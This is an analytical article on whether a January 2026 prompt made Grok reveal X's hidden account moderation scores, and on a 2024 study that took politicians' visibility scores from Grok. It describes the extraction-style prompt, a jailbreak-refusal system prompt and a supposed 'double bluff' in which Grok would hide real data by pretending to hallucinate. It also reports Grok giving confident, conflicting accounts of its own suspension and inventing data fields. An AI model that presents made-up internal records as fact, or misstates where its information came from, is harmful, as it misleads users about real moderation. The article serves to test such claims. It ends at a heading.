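# The January 2026 claim that Grok revealed X's moderation scores for accounts

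## What users claimed, and the background needed to judge it

In January 2026, some users of X (formerly Twitter) said they had found a way to make Grok print hidden moderation data about any account. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and is available inside the X app. It responded to a certain prompt with an account assessment, or "Grok report", that included a moderation score from 1 to 100, which users took to show how offensive X judges the account to be. The reports also listed kinds of objectionable content and how far X was supposedly holding back the account's posts. VICE's *Has Grok Been Tricked Into Revealing What It Really Thinks* credits the discovery to "bored tech analysts" and other enthusiasts on X without naming them. X neither confirmed nor denied that the data were real.

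Something similar had happened in January 2025. According to The Week's *Has Elon Musk’s X platform rolled out social credit score* (2025), users asked Grok 2 for their "X Score" and shared the results, including a 38 out of 100, while others wondered whether X had launched a scoring feature.

The January 2026 claim has three parts: that X keeps a moderation score for each account, that Grok can read it, and that the Grok reports showed it. The third part can be true only if the first two are. But X could keep scores that Grok can't access, or Grok could have access and still make up the numbers on a given day. Proof that X limits some accounts therefore does little to authenticate the reports. X could also be scoring accounts even if Grok is proven to have invented its numbers.

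VICE also raised the possibility that Grok inferred its assessments from public posts. An assessment based on posts could describe an account accurately, and correctly guess that X was limiting it, without containing any figures from X's systems.

### How a post reaches readers

The default view on X is the For You feed, which mixes posts from accounts and topics a person follows with other recommended posts, as X's *Our approach to recommendations* explains. In the May 2026 guide to its published code, X (2026) sets out how software assembles that feed. It gathers candidate posts, then throws out duplicates, old posts and posts by people the reader has blocked or muted. Next, a model estimates how likely this particular reader is to do each of 15 things with each remaining post, such as liking it, replying, lingering on it, blocking its author or reporting it. A formula turns the estimates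 into one number, the ranking score:

ranking score = sum of (weight × probability) over all the actions

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. With invented weights of 1 for a like and −10 for a block, a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a block scores 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the chance of a block doubles, the score falls to zero. A post can therefore rank low without breaking any rule, as PPC Land (2026) pointed out about the first release of the code. The software then makes a few adjustments, for instance to keep one author from filling the feed, and selects the highest-scoring posts. The ranking score applies to one post and one reader, so it is not a standing mark against an account.

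After X ranks posts for the For You feed, a final visibility filter removes those that are deleted or that fall into categories such as spam, violence and gore. X also limits visibility elsewhere on the platform by leaving a post up but showing it in fewer places or to fewer people. According to its *Our range of enforcement options*, X may keep a post out of search results and trends, remove it from timelines, rank it lower among the replies to another post, or show it only on the author's profile.

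Reach, the number of people who see a post or an account, can also fall for reasons other than rule violations. X's *About specific instances when a post’s reach may be limited* mentions experiments, spam detection and technical faults. Users whose audience suddenly shrinks can't easily tell why, which helps explain why they would want a tool that could. According to the same page, X uses many signals "to continually determine how each account should be ranked". This makes some sort of account-level rating plausible, but the page doesn't describe a moderation score. It gives no scale, and its examples of signals are whom people follow, which conversations they join, and who mutes or blocks whom.

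### Labels, shadowbans and the policy of 2023

A label is a tag that X's systems attach to a post or an account, and it can trigger visibility filtering. Some labels are internal. Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker, "Under the hood"* (2026) found one named SPAM_HIGH_RECALL in a file that X supplied about the blogger's account. X's systems had attached it to two of 383 posts as possible spam, and it hid them from recommendations to people who did not follow the account. The label did not include a number for how bad the posts were.

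Other labels are public notices, which stem from Twitter's "Freedom of Speech, Not Freedom of Reach" policy. In April 2023, the company, not yet renamed X, announced that, where appropriate, it would leave up posts that might break its rules, make them harder to find, and add a public label naming the policy in question. It admitted that it had not been open about such restrictions before.

The public labels went live on 24 April 2023, as Engadget's *Twitter starts putting labels on tweets with restricted reach* reported, and at first covered only hateful conduct. The company stressed that they applied to single posts, not whole accounts, according to Engadget's *Twitter will label tweets limited due to hate policy violations*. That September, a designer at X showed mock-ups of a notice for entire accounts (Morris, 2023, *Twitter/X previews what ‘shadowbans’ will look like*). The notice would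 warn people that X might keep their posts out of timelines, trends and search.

Users apply the older word "shadowban" to a limit on reach that the affected person is not told about. *Revealing The Secret Power*, by Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, uses "shadow banning" more broadly, for reducing the visibility of content in general. Twitter's own definition, which Morris quotes, was much narrower. It covered only deliberately hiding someone's content from everyone but its author, without the author's knowledge, so it excluded a post that was missing from search but still reached followers.

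So a user who complains of a shadowban and a company that denies shadowbanning can both be right about the same account. Musk himself has used the word loosely. He accused Twitter's former management of shadowbanning, based on internal records about visibility filtering, and around the same time promised an update that would show people whether they had "been shadowbanned", why, and how to appeal. When X released a tool for looking up labels in August 2026, it avoided the word, as Roboin Blog noted, but acknowledged practices that most users would call shadowbanning.

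### Four uses of the Grok name

The claim is plausible in large part because X uses Grok technology to rank and moderate posts. But "Grok" refers to several systems that do different jobs.

People type questions to the chatbot in its own app, on its website or within X. The January 2026 reports came from the chatbot, and VICE found that people could still open old reports through links to shared Grok conversations. On X, a user can also tag the chatbot's @grok account in a reply, and it answers publicly in the thread. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested the app, the website and this account as separate access points. In July 2025 a user asked @grok about a post that X had flagged. The account replied that it was not X's moderation team and, as Dallas Express reported, that it could not access internal moderation data. The reply is only weak evidence that it lacked access,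 since a chatbot can be wrong about itself.

The model that ranks the For You feed is different from the Grok chatbot. X adapted the design of Grok-1, a language model that xAI had released openly, to predict likes, replies and blocks. The ranking model outputs a set of probabilities, and users can't converse with it. X calls it "Grok-based", which makes it easy to confuse with the chatbot. For example, Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* discusses what role "the Grok AI model" plays in ordering the feed, a phrase that many readers would take to mean the chatbot.

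X's code includes Grox, a component that uses models to classify posts, detect spam and help enforce policies. Hutchinson (2026), in *X updates its engagement bait detection*, reported in July that X was also using Grok technology to remove accounts from its revenue-sharing programme for creators if they solicit engagement.

Even if Grok moderates X, the Grok chatbot would not necessarily have access to the results, because systems built on the same technology do not share a memory. A classifier receives a post and returns a category, and other software stores that category in a database. The chatbot runs separately, using its training, the current conversation, and whatever its operator's software fetches for it. It could read a moderation record only if engineers connected it to the database and gave it permission to use it. The shared name does not show whether X's engineers did this.

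### How a chatbot can print data that came from no database

A language model produces text by calculating, from the text so far, a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model first to predict vast amounts of existing text well and then to give useful answers. Besides the user's question, the text the model works from includes the system prompt, which comes first and contains the operator's standing instructions to the chatbot. It may also include search results or other material that the operator's software has looked up.

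The Grok reports came in JSON, a plain-text format that stores data as named fields with values. Programs exchange data in it all the time, so it has a technical look, but it is only text and anyone can type it. These three lines are invented:

```
{ "account": "example_user",
  "offence_score": 41,
  "reach_limited": true }
```

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an account's moderation record in this format. Once the model has written "offence_score" and the colon, it will most likely write a number next. If software has fetched a real record containing 41, the model will probably copy the 41. Without a record, the model can still produce a number, perhaps one that suits the tone of the account's posts, and that may also be 41. The user sees the same line in both cases. Training data contain a great deal of JSON, so a language model can easily produce plausible field names and correctly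 placed brackets, and these are almost no evidence of where the values came from. A match between a report and a record that only X holds would be far better evidence.

A false or invented statement that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. The same basic procedure can produce correct answers and invented ones, and it doesn't check which it has produced. A model can therefore hallucinate without wishing to please anyone or knowing the truth, so VICE goes too far in describing hallucination as the model supplying what it thinks people want "even if it knows it's false".

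### Timeline

X made promises about openness the same month the reports circulated, but it did not offer users a label file they could compare with a Grok report until August.

- **10 January 2026.** Musk promised to publish within seven days all the code that decides which ordinary posts and advertisements X recommends, and to repeat the exercise every four weeks, according to the Reuters report in DZRH News' *Musk's X to open source new algorithm in seven days* (2026).
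- **January 2026, exact day unknown.** Users circulated the Grok reports. VICE's article is undated but treats late January as still to come, so the reports may have appeared before or after X published its code.
- **20 January 2026.** X released code for the For You feed, three days late. PPC Land noted that it left out the weights in the ranking formula and the code for advertisements.
- **15 May 2026.** X updated the release and added Grox, so the code for its post classifiers became public some months after the Grok reports.
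- **13 August 2026.** X published much more of the code, this time with the weights, and began testing Under the Hood, a settings page where users can download a summary of the labels on their account and posts. Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) carried the company's statement, which says that people should be able to find out for themselves "whether a platform is limiting their reach". Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes TechCrunch's estimate that the published code had grown 10 to 15 times larger.

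## What Grok returned, and a test with an invented score

The prompt behind the Grok reports specified a field named "Semantic_Contextual_Scoring_OHI_V3". Grok replied in JSON and expanded OHI as "Online Hostility Index". VICE, which tried the prompt itself, found no public documentation of such an index outside Grok's output. It wondered whether the idea came partly from research on online political hostility by Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen of Aarhus University, and also mentioned the Pew Research Center's Social Hostilities Index, which covers offline religious and social tensions. The only visible link is the word "hostility", which a language model could produce without drawing on either source.

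The article doesn't say where users got the field name. This matters because a name copied from a leaked X document would be evidence for a real scoring system, while one made up by a user or Grok would not. The article also omits the full prompt. VICE appears to be the only outlet that described these fields, and neither the full prompt nor a shared report containing them has surfaced elsewhere. An undated IBTimes UK article, *X Algorithm Update Tracks Suppressed Topics, Changing Posting Behaviour*, repeats a TikTok user's statement that X "now shows you how censored or suppressed your account is", as though X had launched such a feature. The TikTok user may have meant the Grok reports, but that article never mentions Grok, so it can't corroborate them.

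### The fields

Five field names appear in the article, with these explanations:

| Field | What VICE took it to mean |
|---|---|
| hidden_reputation_score | A score attached to a user ID, which may affect the account's reach and how easily people find it |
| for_you_push_level | Whether the account's posts surface in the For You feed |
| current_reach_suppression_severity | How strongly X is holding the account back, from "None" to "Extreme" |
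| search_visibility | If "Suppressed", people who don't follow the account can't see its posts |
| reply_deboost_active | If "true", Grok hides replies to the account by default |

The reports also showed whether an account paid for X's Premium subscription. Some paying accounts still showed signs of restriction, so VICE concluded that payment doesn't exempt an account, though it might buy some leniency. Another entry covered advertising eligibility, which flagged accounts had supposedly lost.

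These meanings are guesses based on the names, since the reports came without a key. Two seem doubtful. The name search_visibility would more naturally describe whether posts appear in search results, and hiding posts from search is a much milder restriction than hiding them from everyone but followers. "Reply deboost" sounds like a lower ranking for the replies an account writes, rather than a block on the replies it receives.

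Some of the fields correspond roughly to restrictions that X describes on its public help pages, so the resemblance is only weak evidence of a leak. The word "hidden" in hidden_reputation_score is also a little suspicious. Engineers would have little reason to add it to a field name in their own database, where almost everything is hidden from users. But engineers do choose odd names, so this shouldn't carry much weight.

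### What the reports said about particular accounts

VICE ran ten accounts through the prompt and quoted part of each result. Grok described VICE's own account as steady journalistic output that complied with X's guidelines. It also found no violations by the actor Danny DeVito, listing his posts about feeding turtles, his fondness for a particular Italian sandwich, his birthday wishes and his excitement about sport.

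The report on a large account that posts gore was harsher. It described short clips of accidents, fights and occasional executions, and noted that the account added warnings and country flags. It said the account had a blue check but faced "significant algorithmic throttling" and continued monitoring. Grok put a large verified account opposed to the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, under "Hate and Harassment". It connected the account's criticism of Israel with anti-Jewish tropes and said the account's posts got little amplification beyond a nationalist audience.

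Grok rated a climate activist connected to Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil "Low-Moderate" for misinformation. According to the report, the activist was alarmist about the climate but gave sources and told no deliberate falsehoods. Grok found no hateful content from an adult performer who posts furry-themed material, and said enforcement leaned towards restrictions and labels rather than suspension.

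The claim centres on a score from 1 to 100, but the article's text doesn't quote a score for any of the ten accounts. The lead picture is an agency photograph, not a screenshot of a report, and the text doesn't discuss any scores that other images might show. Readers therefore can't compare the gore account's score with DeVito's, or check whether the same account got the same score twice.

### How much of this needed access to X's records

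Very little of the quoted material seems to have required access to moderation records. The turtles and sandwiches Grok mentioned for DeVito are on his public page. For dril, a well-known humorist, Grok quoted the profile text and mentioned links to Patreon and merchandise. It described a British livestreamer with a chaotic reputation as a family man who posts about the weather, his daughter's toys and good days out, as one would expect from a summary of his recent posts. Most of these details would have no obvious use in a moderation record. The real label file that Roboin Blog later downloaded from X contained labels and counts, with no descriptions of the blogger's interests.

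People were already using Grok to assess accounts in this way. Five months before the reports circulated, Security Boulevard (2025) published a guide to investigating X accounts that includes a prompt for detecting scams. The reader pastes in an account's handle, and Grok returns an assessment with a confidence level. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), a study of 41,735 public exchanges with Grok from August to November 2025, reports that users asked Grok to work out their personality type, IQ or ideal profession from their history on X. X presumably has no database of its users' IQs, so any IQ Grok gave must have been an estimate or an invention.

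Some statements in the reports, such as those about throttling and monitoring, go beyond public posts. But they fit the type of account so well that someone who knew X's policies could guess them. For example, one would expect X to limit a gore account but not DeVito's. The report on a service that generates AI girlfriends mentions "typical reach limitations applied to adult/promotional accounts", which describes a class of accounts. None of the quoted passages identifies a restricted post or gives the date a restriction began. Grok described its report on the adult performer as an assessment "based on observed patterns". A chatbot's description of its own methods is poor evidence, but this one gives no indication that Grok consulted a database.

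The repeated wording is more informative. DeVito's report and that of Mr Uekusa, a Japanese comedian who pulls tablecloths from under table settings, contain the same sentence, which clears each man of hate speech, antisemitic tropes, conspiracies, dehumanisation, stereotyping and targeting protected groups "(Jewish ethnicity/religion or others)". Posts about turtles or tablecloths give no reason to mention antisemitism, so the most likely explanation is that the prompt listed these categories and Grok worked through them for every account. This is an inference, as the full prompt isn't public. The phrase "unfiltered, optics-neutral assessment", in the adult performer's report, also reads as if it repeats a user's instructions.

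A real moderation system could also produce repeated sentences by printing a fixed text for every account that passes its checks, but then the wording should be the same for all of them. The two adult accounts got looser versions of the list, with some categories missing and others renamed. A language model paraphrasing its instructions would produce that sort of variation.

The JSON format probably made the answers look more certain, because a field called current_reach_suppression_severity needs a value and has less room than a sentence for an attribution or a "maybe". Mei and colleagues classified 4.6% of their exchanges as questions about X or its users, and some of those users asked why X was allegedly censoring their own accounts. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 182,707 public conversation threads involving Grok from March to October 2025. It quotes an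 exchange in which a user asked how two people whose accounts X had restricted in Turkey had threatened national security. Grok attributed the accusation of inciting hatred to the Turkish authorities and added that X contested the restrictions. The January reports, by contrast, give no source for their statements about an account's reach. The comparison is loose, because the Turkish case involved government demands and the reply may have come from a different version of Grok.

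### Whether invented reports would still reveal Grok's training

VICE argued that the reports are informative even if Grok made them up, because they may give away "what it has been trained to notice". This is partly right, since training affects everything a language model writes, including what it makes up. But the prompt also affects the output, and the two influences are hard to separate in these reports. VICE concluded that Grok is very interested in antisemitism, but if the prompt asked about antisemitism, the interest came from whoever wrote the prompt. The name of the score could also have had an effect, since asking for a hostility index invites comments about hostility.

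Even if the categories came from Grok's training, they would not necessarily be the ones X uses in moderation. A chatbot can learn about hate speech rules from X's public policies, news articles and online arguments. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examines the company's published code, lists "slop" (cheap, mass-produced content), spam, low quality and political inclination among the things that Grok models label there. The article's list of flagged content omits the first three and mostly covers hate, misinformation and violence. That list is incomplete, according to the article, so the mismatch isn't conclusive, but it does make it seem less likely that the reports reflect X's classifiers.

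Someone could test the argument by replacing the categories in the prompt with others, such as gambling and cruelty to animals, and running it on DeVito's account again. If Grok then cleared him of promoting gambling, the categories in the first report almost certainly came from the prompt.

### The invented score

To test whether Grok's response depended on the OHI name, VICE invented another score name, "Comparative_Reach_Dynamics_SAP_V4", and asked Grok for that score. Grok returned a similar block of JSON with moderation data. When asked what SAP stood for, it returned "Signal-Amplified Projection".

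Grok must have hallucinated that expansion. The article's author had invented the acronym, so no record at X could have contained it. Grok may have made up "Online Hostility Index" in the same way, so its explanation of OHI is not evidence that X has such an index.

The moderation data are harder to interpret. VICE doesn't say whether they described the same account as an earlier report or whether the values agreed. It introduces hidden_reputation_score and the other field names immediately after this test, saying they appeared "after entering this query", but it isn't clear which of the two queries this means. If it means the second, the article's most striking field names come from a report about a score that doesn't exist.

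### How far the test should change one's mind

Suppose Grok either looked up the data in X's records or made it up. The test result is evidence for whichever possibility made that result more likely, and the more likely it made it, compared with the other, the stronger the evidence.

If Grok was looking up data, a request for a score that doesn't exist should normally have produced an error or an empty result. It could still have produced a full report if the software ignored the unfamiliar name and fetched everything it had on the account, or if the lookup failed and the language model made up the missing data. Suppose the chance of a full report in this case was 20%.

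If Grok was making up the data, it would probably have produced a full report for an invented score name too. But chatbots sometimes reply that they don't recognise a term, and Mei and colleagues saw little tendency in Grok's public replies to agree with users who were wrong. These two points keep the estimated probability of a full report, if Grok was making up the data, to roughly 80%.

Now take a reader who began with no preference and gave each possibility 50%. Multiplying each starting figure by the chance of the result gives:

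lookup: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

composition: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

Lookup accounts for 0.10 out of a total of 0.50, so the reader should now give it 20%. All these figures are illustrative, and other choices lead to quite different answers:

| Belief in lookup before the test | Chance of the result if lookup | Chance of the result if composition | Belief in lookup after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
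| 50% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 80% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 38% |
| 50% | 5% | 80% | 6% |

In every row, the result makes lookup less likely, but how much less depends heavily on the second column, the chance that a Grok with real access would invent a result after a failed search. The article gives no way to estimate that chance. It reports a single trial, leaves out the exact wording, and doesn't say whether the invented name went into a new conversation. If Grok had already produced an OHI report in the same conversation, it could have imitated the layout and reused the values, whether or not that first report was real. This brings the chances of the result with and without real access closer together, which makes the test weaker.

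Testing more invented names would add little evidence. Suppose that 20% of possible lookup systems always make up a report after a failed search, that 80% of possible composing systems always write one for an invented name, and that the rest never do. If ten invented names all produced reports, the odds would be the same as after the first. The uncertainty is mainly about how Grok works, and a system that makes up one report will probably make up ten, so reducing that uncertainty much further takes a different kind of test.

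The result also weakens the original reports as evidence, which is probably the main lesson of the test. Many users seem to have found the reports convincing because they were so detailed. Someone might have expected Grok to produce such a report 90% of the time if it had access and only 20% of the time if it didn't. A detailed report would then favour access by 4.5 to 1. But if Grok would do it 80% of the time without access, the ratio falls to about 1.1 to 1, and the detail is barely evidence of access. The test doesn't rule out a lookup, but it removes much of the reason to believe in one.

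### The "double bluff"

Another possibility, according to VICE, is that Grok has access to the real data and was covering its tracks "by pretending to hallucinate". In that case, it would have made up data for the nonexistent score so that people would dismiss the real data as well.

No result of the invented-name test could count as evidence against the theory that Grok was bluffing. Grok would be expected to return fake data whether it was hallucinating or only pretending to, and if it had refused, a believer in the bluff could have said that it was guarding its secrets. Because the two explanations make the result equally likely, it can't change anyone's relative confidence in them, which still depends on how plausible each one was at the start. Hallucination is a common fault of language models and requires no special assumptions. The bluff requires Grok to have access to X's records,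 recognise which field names are genuine, want to keep the records secret, and carry out a plan for doing so.

The plan would also be strange. Grok would have to give the secret data to anyone who asked for OHI, then try to discredit that data when someone asked for SAP. This problem goes away if the OHI data were fake too, but then the reports didn't show X's real scores, and the claim that they did is false.

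A narrower version of the idea can be tested without settling what Grok was trying to do. If the OHI reports were genuine and the SAP report was a decoy, an account's OHI values should be stable and match restrictions its owner can confirm, while its SAP values should not.

### Grok's denial and the apparent patch

By the time the article appeared, Grok was telling users that the OHI prompt did not return real internal moderation data. VICE wrote that this might be true, but that a "nefarious" model would give the same answer.

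The denial is also weak evidence because a chatbot can be wrong about itself. In August 2025, X briefly suspended Grok's own account. When asked why, Grok first said it was suspended for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide. According to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025), it also blamed technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct and users who had flagged its answers. VICE described the explanations as conflicting. Musk called the suspension a "dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason for it.

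If Musk was right, Grok could not see even its own account's moderation record that summer. He had an interest in playing down Grok's first explanation, and X could have given Grok more access by January 2026, so his remark doesn't prove much about the later reports. The episode does show that Grok will explain a moderation decision at length, in several incompatible ways, when it has no reliable information about the decision.

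The denial is therefore weak evidence, and the reports call for the same caution. Anyone who believes the scores because Grok presented them as internal data is relying on Grok to identify the source of its information correctly, and its later answers contradict what it said about that source.

VICE also noticed that the loophole seemed closed to new queries, while old reports stayed available through shared links. On its face this suggests that X was stopping a leak, but X would also have had good reason to stop Grok from giving out fake moderation files, which would mislead users and embarrass the company at least as much.

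The prompt may have stopped working without a deliberate fix. Companies often revise their models and system prompts, and any revision can break a prompt that used to work. elifuzz, a website that collects system prompts, has a copy of one for Grok dated 17 February 2026. It instructs the model to briefly refuse any request it identifies as a jailbreak, meaning a prompt designed to get around its rules. Such an instruction could block a request for secret scores whether or not the scores existed. The copy comes from a third party and is later than the reports, so it only shows that this explanation is possible. The denial and the patch may even have been the same thing, if Grok had merely started to answer the prompt with a disclaimer. The article doesn't report what new queries returned.

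The surviving links are weak evidence that Grok invented the scores. If X had discovered a leak of real moderation records, it would probably have wanted to take down the existing copies as well as block new ones. But X might have overlooked the copies, or decided that removing them would look like a confession.

### Tests that would tell more

The easiest test is to ask Grok for the same account's score ten times within an hour, each time in a new conversation with memory of earlier chats switched off. A stored score should stay the same or almost the same, so results such as 41, 63, 38 and 55 would show that Grok was not reading them from a record. Identical results would not prove that it was, because a model given the same posts and instructions may produce the same number each time.

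Another check is to ask about an account that doesn't exist. Grok should have no moderation record to return and no posts to summarise, so a complete report on a made-up handle would show that it fills in the fields even when it has no data. An account with no posts would be a similar test. X might hold some data on it, but Grok would have nothing public from which to infer a personality or a list of offences.

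Stronger evidence would come from accounts whose restrictions are already known. The search_visibility field is the easiest to check, since anyone can log in from a second account and search for the posts. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the two most common ways for users to diagnose a shadowban were noticing a drop in engagement (44%) and checking from a second account (42%). The second account is a much better method here, because engagement falls for many reasons.

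Since August 2026, some users have also been able to compare Grok's answers with X's own label file. According to Roboin Blog, during the pilot this requires an account at least a year old with ten or more posts in the previous month. The owner would have to keep the file private until the test was over, so that Grok couldn't find it in a search. General agreement would not be enough, because Grok could guess that a gore account probably has labels. Matching an exact figure, such as the two labelled posts out of 383 in the blogger's file, would be much stronger evidence, because a guess would rarely get both numbers right.

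The label file may not show every restriction on an account, though. *Demoted, but not labelled*, onyxdigital's reading of X's code, found that X exempts some accounts from a certain label but can still give their posts a reply ranking score of zero. Missing a label that was in the file would count against Grok, but if Grok reported a restriction that wasn't in the file, the tester couldn't be sure it was wrong.

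The most decisive test would use pairs of accounts with similar topics, tone, age and number of followers, where only one account in each pair has a label that outsiders can't see. The tester would ask Grok for a report on each account and note which one it rated as more restricted. Without access to X's records, Grok should be right about half the time. With ten pairs, it would get all ten right by guessing only once in 1,024 attempts, nine or more about 1% of the time, and eight or more over 5% of the time, so eight correct answers would be suggestive at best.

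Good pairs would be hard to find, because X usually labels accounts for something they have posted. A tester could instead compare a single account before and after a label appears or expires, over a period when its posts hardly changed. A tester could also give the same public posts to a different chatbot and ask it to guess which accounts X has restricted. If that chatbot did as well as Grok, Grok's success would not show that it had special access.

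Even if the original prompt no longer works, the shared conversations from January 2026 could provide some of the missing repetitions, because several people may well have asked about the same famous accounts in the same week. Two reports that gave one account very different scores on the same day would be strong evidence against a stored score, and finding them would not require X's help.

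## Account scores that Grok gave for American politicians in 2024

The Media Research Center, a conservative American watchdog, published two studies on 15 July 2024, eighteen months before the Grok reports circulated. The studies gave visibility scores from 0 to 100, obtained from Grok, for members of Congress and for three possible running mates of Donald Trump. Unlike VICE, the group published both numbers and a method, so its results can be checked.

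### How the group obtained the scores

From 7 to 25 June 2024, researchers asked Grok to rate each politician on four measures. NewsBusters' *Exposed X Algorithm Propping Up Harris Amid Trump VP Announcement* (2024), published on the group's own news site, describes them as Mass Appeal (diversity of followers), Reputation (supposed reliability), Toxicity (offensive or harmful content) and Follower (how well the account keeps its followers). On 1 and 2 July, the researchers asked Grok eight times how much each measure counts towards an account's visibility. The answers varied a little, so the researchers averaged them to get weights of 38% for Mass Appeal, 30% for Reputation, 21% for Toxicity and 11% for Follower, which they used to combine the four ratings into one score.

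The article says the study used both X's published code and Grok, but in the method it describes, every rating and weight came from Grok.

The Washington Examiner's *X boosts radicals on the Left and considers Schumer ‘King of Congress’* (2024) gives Democrats higher average scores than Republicans in both chambers: 82.4 to 66.8 in the Senate and 67 to 58.6 in the House. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had the highest score of any lawmaker, 92. The group concluded that X was actively boosting Democrats in an election year, and blamed a "radical remnant" of employees working against Musk.

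Neither article includes a reply from X. In May, before the studies came out, Musk had told Senator Mike Lee that neither conservatives nor progressives should be throttled and that he would investigate.

The conclusion about employees would be doubtful even if Grok had read real scores. Kamala Harris, whom the group compared with Trump's possible running mates, was vice president and had a huge audience. A score that rewards a large and varied following could favour her without anyone at X intervening. The visibility of posts also followed a different pattern later that year. *Tech billionaire Elon Musk’s social media posts have had a ‘sudden boost’* (Andrejevic and Graham, 2024) found that conservative accounts had gained more visibility than progressive ones since July. Most of that period came after the group's tests, so the finding doesn't establish what X was doing in June.

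### Two totals that need different formulas

Media Research Center's *Sen. J.D. Vance* gives three of Vance's four ratings and his total. NewsBusters gives all four for Harris.

| Measure | Weight | Harris | Vance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Appeal | 38% | 85 | 60 |
| Reputation | 30% | 72 | 50 |
| Toxicity | 21% | 25 | 70 |
| Follower | 11% | 90 | not given |
| Published total | | 79.53 | 58.125 |

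A high toxicity rating ought to lower the total. The usual way to arrange this is to invert the rating, which means subtracting it from 100 before applying the weight. Harris's total fits that method:

toxicity inverted: 0.38 × 85 + 0.30 × 72 + 0.21 × 75 + 0.11 × 90 = 79.55

toxicity as given: 0.38 × 85 + 0.30 × 72 + 0.21 × 25 + 0.11 × 90 = 69.05

The first result is within 0.02 of the published figure, a gap that rounding in the weights can explain. The second is more than ten points too low.

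Vance's total doesn't fit the same method. With his toxicity of 70 inverted to 30, the three known ratings contribute 22.8 + 15 + 6.3 = 44.1 points. The Follower rating, weighted at 11%, would have to be 127.5 to supply the other 14.025 points, but the scale stops at 100, and rounding can't explain a gap that large. If toxicity is not inverted, the three ratings contribute 52.5 points, and the Follower rating comes out at about 51. A Follower rating of exactly 50 would give a total of 58.0, close enough for rounding to explain the difference.

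Toxicity lowers the total in the formula that fits Harris's score but raises it in the one that fits Vance's. The researchers may have forgotten to invert Vance's rating, or the figure may be a misprint. Grok may also have used a scale on which 70 meant fairly harmless, in which case the total is right and the label is wrong. The discrepancy doesn't appear to reflect bias toward Vance's party. With a Follower rating of 50 and toxicity inverted, Vance would have scored 49.6, widening the gap with Harris.

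The mismatch means that the published totals can't all have come from one formula at X, although the group presented them as X's own scores. It doesn't show that Grok invented the ratings, because the group calculated the totals itself.

### Weights that changed, and scores that repeated

The eight different answers about the weights are better evidence about Grok. Weights read from a stored formula should not have changed over two days, unless X kept revising the formula. A language model's estimates would probably vary this way, with Mass Appeal and Reputation always in the top two places while the exact percentages changed.

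Averaging the answers hid this problem. Averaging repeated weighings of the same parcel makes sense because the random errors partly cancel, but if Grok was guessing, the average of eight guesses is only a steadier guess. The average can also look very precise, but the three decimal places in Vance's 58.125 probably come from dividing by eight.

Media Research Center's *Exclusive X includes zero right leaning media outlets* (2025) repeated the exercise a year later with news outlets instead of politicians. A script sent the questions to Grok through xAI's API on three days in September 2025. The researchers averaged the three sets of ratings and again took the weights from Grok. Left-leaning outlets had an average visibility score of 83, and right-leaning outlets had an average of 72. Whatever the weights were, these averages make sense only if toxicity was inverted, so Vance's total looks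 like the exception.

Six right-leaning outlets, including The Epoch Times and One America News Network, had a reputation rating of exactly 60. Software that calculated scores from each account's followers and connections would be unlikely to produce the same round number so often, but people asked for a rough rating out of 100 often pick a multiple of five. The 2024 ratings follow a similar pattern, with 85, 25 and 90 for Harris, 60, 50 and 70 for Vance, and 50 for the reputation of another possible running mate, Doug Burgum. The article gives only averages, so readers can't check whether an outlet's ratings changed across the three days.

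In a second test, the researchers asked Grok political questions, such as whether Trump was a good president, and complained that it relied on left-leaning sources. In its answer about two heads of the Federal Communications Commission, three of the 19 outlets it cited were right-leaning. This might explain the gap in scores between left and right. If Grok also relies on left-leaning sources when it estimates how reputable an outlet or a politician is, it could rate conservatives lower without any bias in X's ranking. The second test covered only a few questions. The group does not seem to have considered that its two findings might have the same cause.

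The group counted 75% of right-leaning outlets below its reputation threshold in 2024 and 29% in 2025, and concluded that censorship on X had "drastically decreased". Grok also changed over that year, so the drop could reflect a different model giving more generous ratings.

### The threshold of 65

The group also took its threshold from Grok. When the researchers asked how the scores had been produced, Grok's answer gave 65 as the minimum Tweepcred "required for a user to be recommended on Twitter". Tweepcred is the account reputation score in the code that Twitter published in 2023, and the group treated Grok's Reputation rating as the same score. On that reading, X was not recommending Vance or Burgum to anyone, since both had a 50.

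The group considered the threshold confirmed because Javi Lopez, a technology entrepreneur, had posted the same number. Lopez wrote that with a Tweepcred above 65 "you're in luck", and that anyone below it was "out of the game". The post dates from 25 October 2023, about eight months before the group questioned Grok. According to Mei and colleagues, xAI released the first Grok model in November 2023, so Lopez can't have got the number from Grok. But Grok could easily have got it from Lopez, or from someone repeating the claim, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence for the threshold. Grok also still called the platform Twitter about a year after it was renamed, which is consistent with copying, though many people still use the old name.

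Companies that sell tools to X users still cite the threshold of 65, but they describe it differently. Circleboom's *What is a good Tweepcred score on Twitter* calls it "a widely cited threshold rather than a published hard line". tweethunter's *TweepCred Calculator* attributes it to X's code but describes a milder rule, under which X considers only about three posts from an account below 65. *X Algorithm System Diagram*, a programmer's reading of the code, lists a Tweepcred threshold of 25 for posting links without spam filtering and doesn't mention 65. If the milder rule is correct, Grok misstated a limit on the number of posts as a complete exclusion.

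Grok's version would have been easy to test in 2024. Finding one post by Vance marked as a recommendation in the For You feed of someone who didn't follow him would have shown that either the threshold or his score of 50 was wrong. The group's description of its method doesn't mention such a check.

### What the group had right

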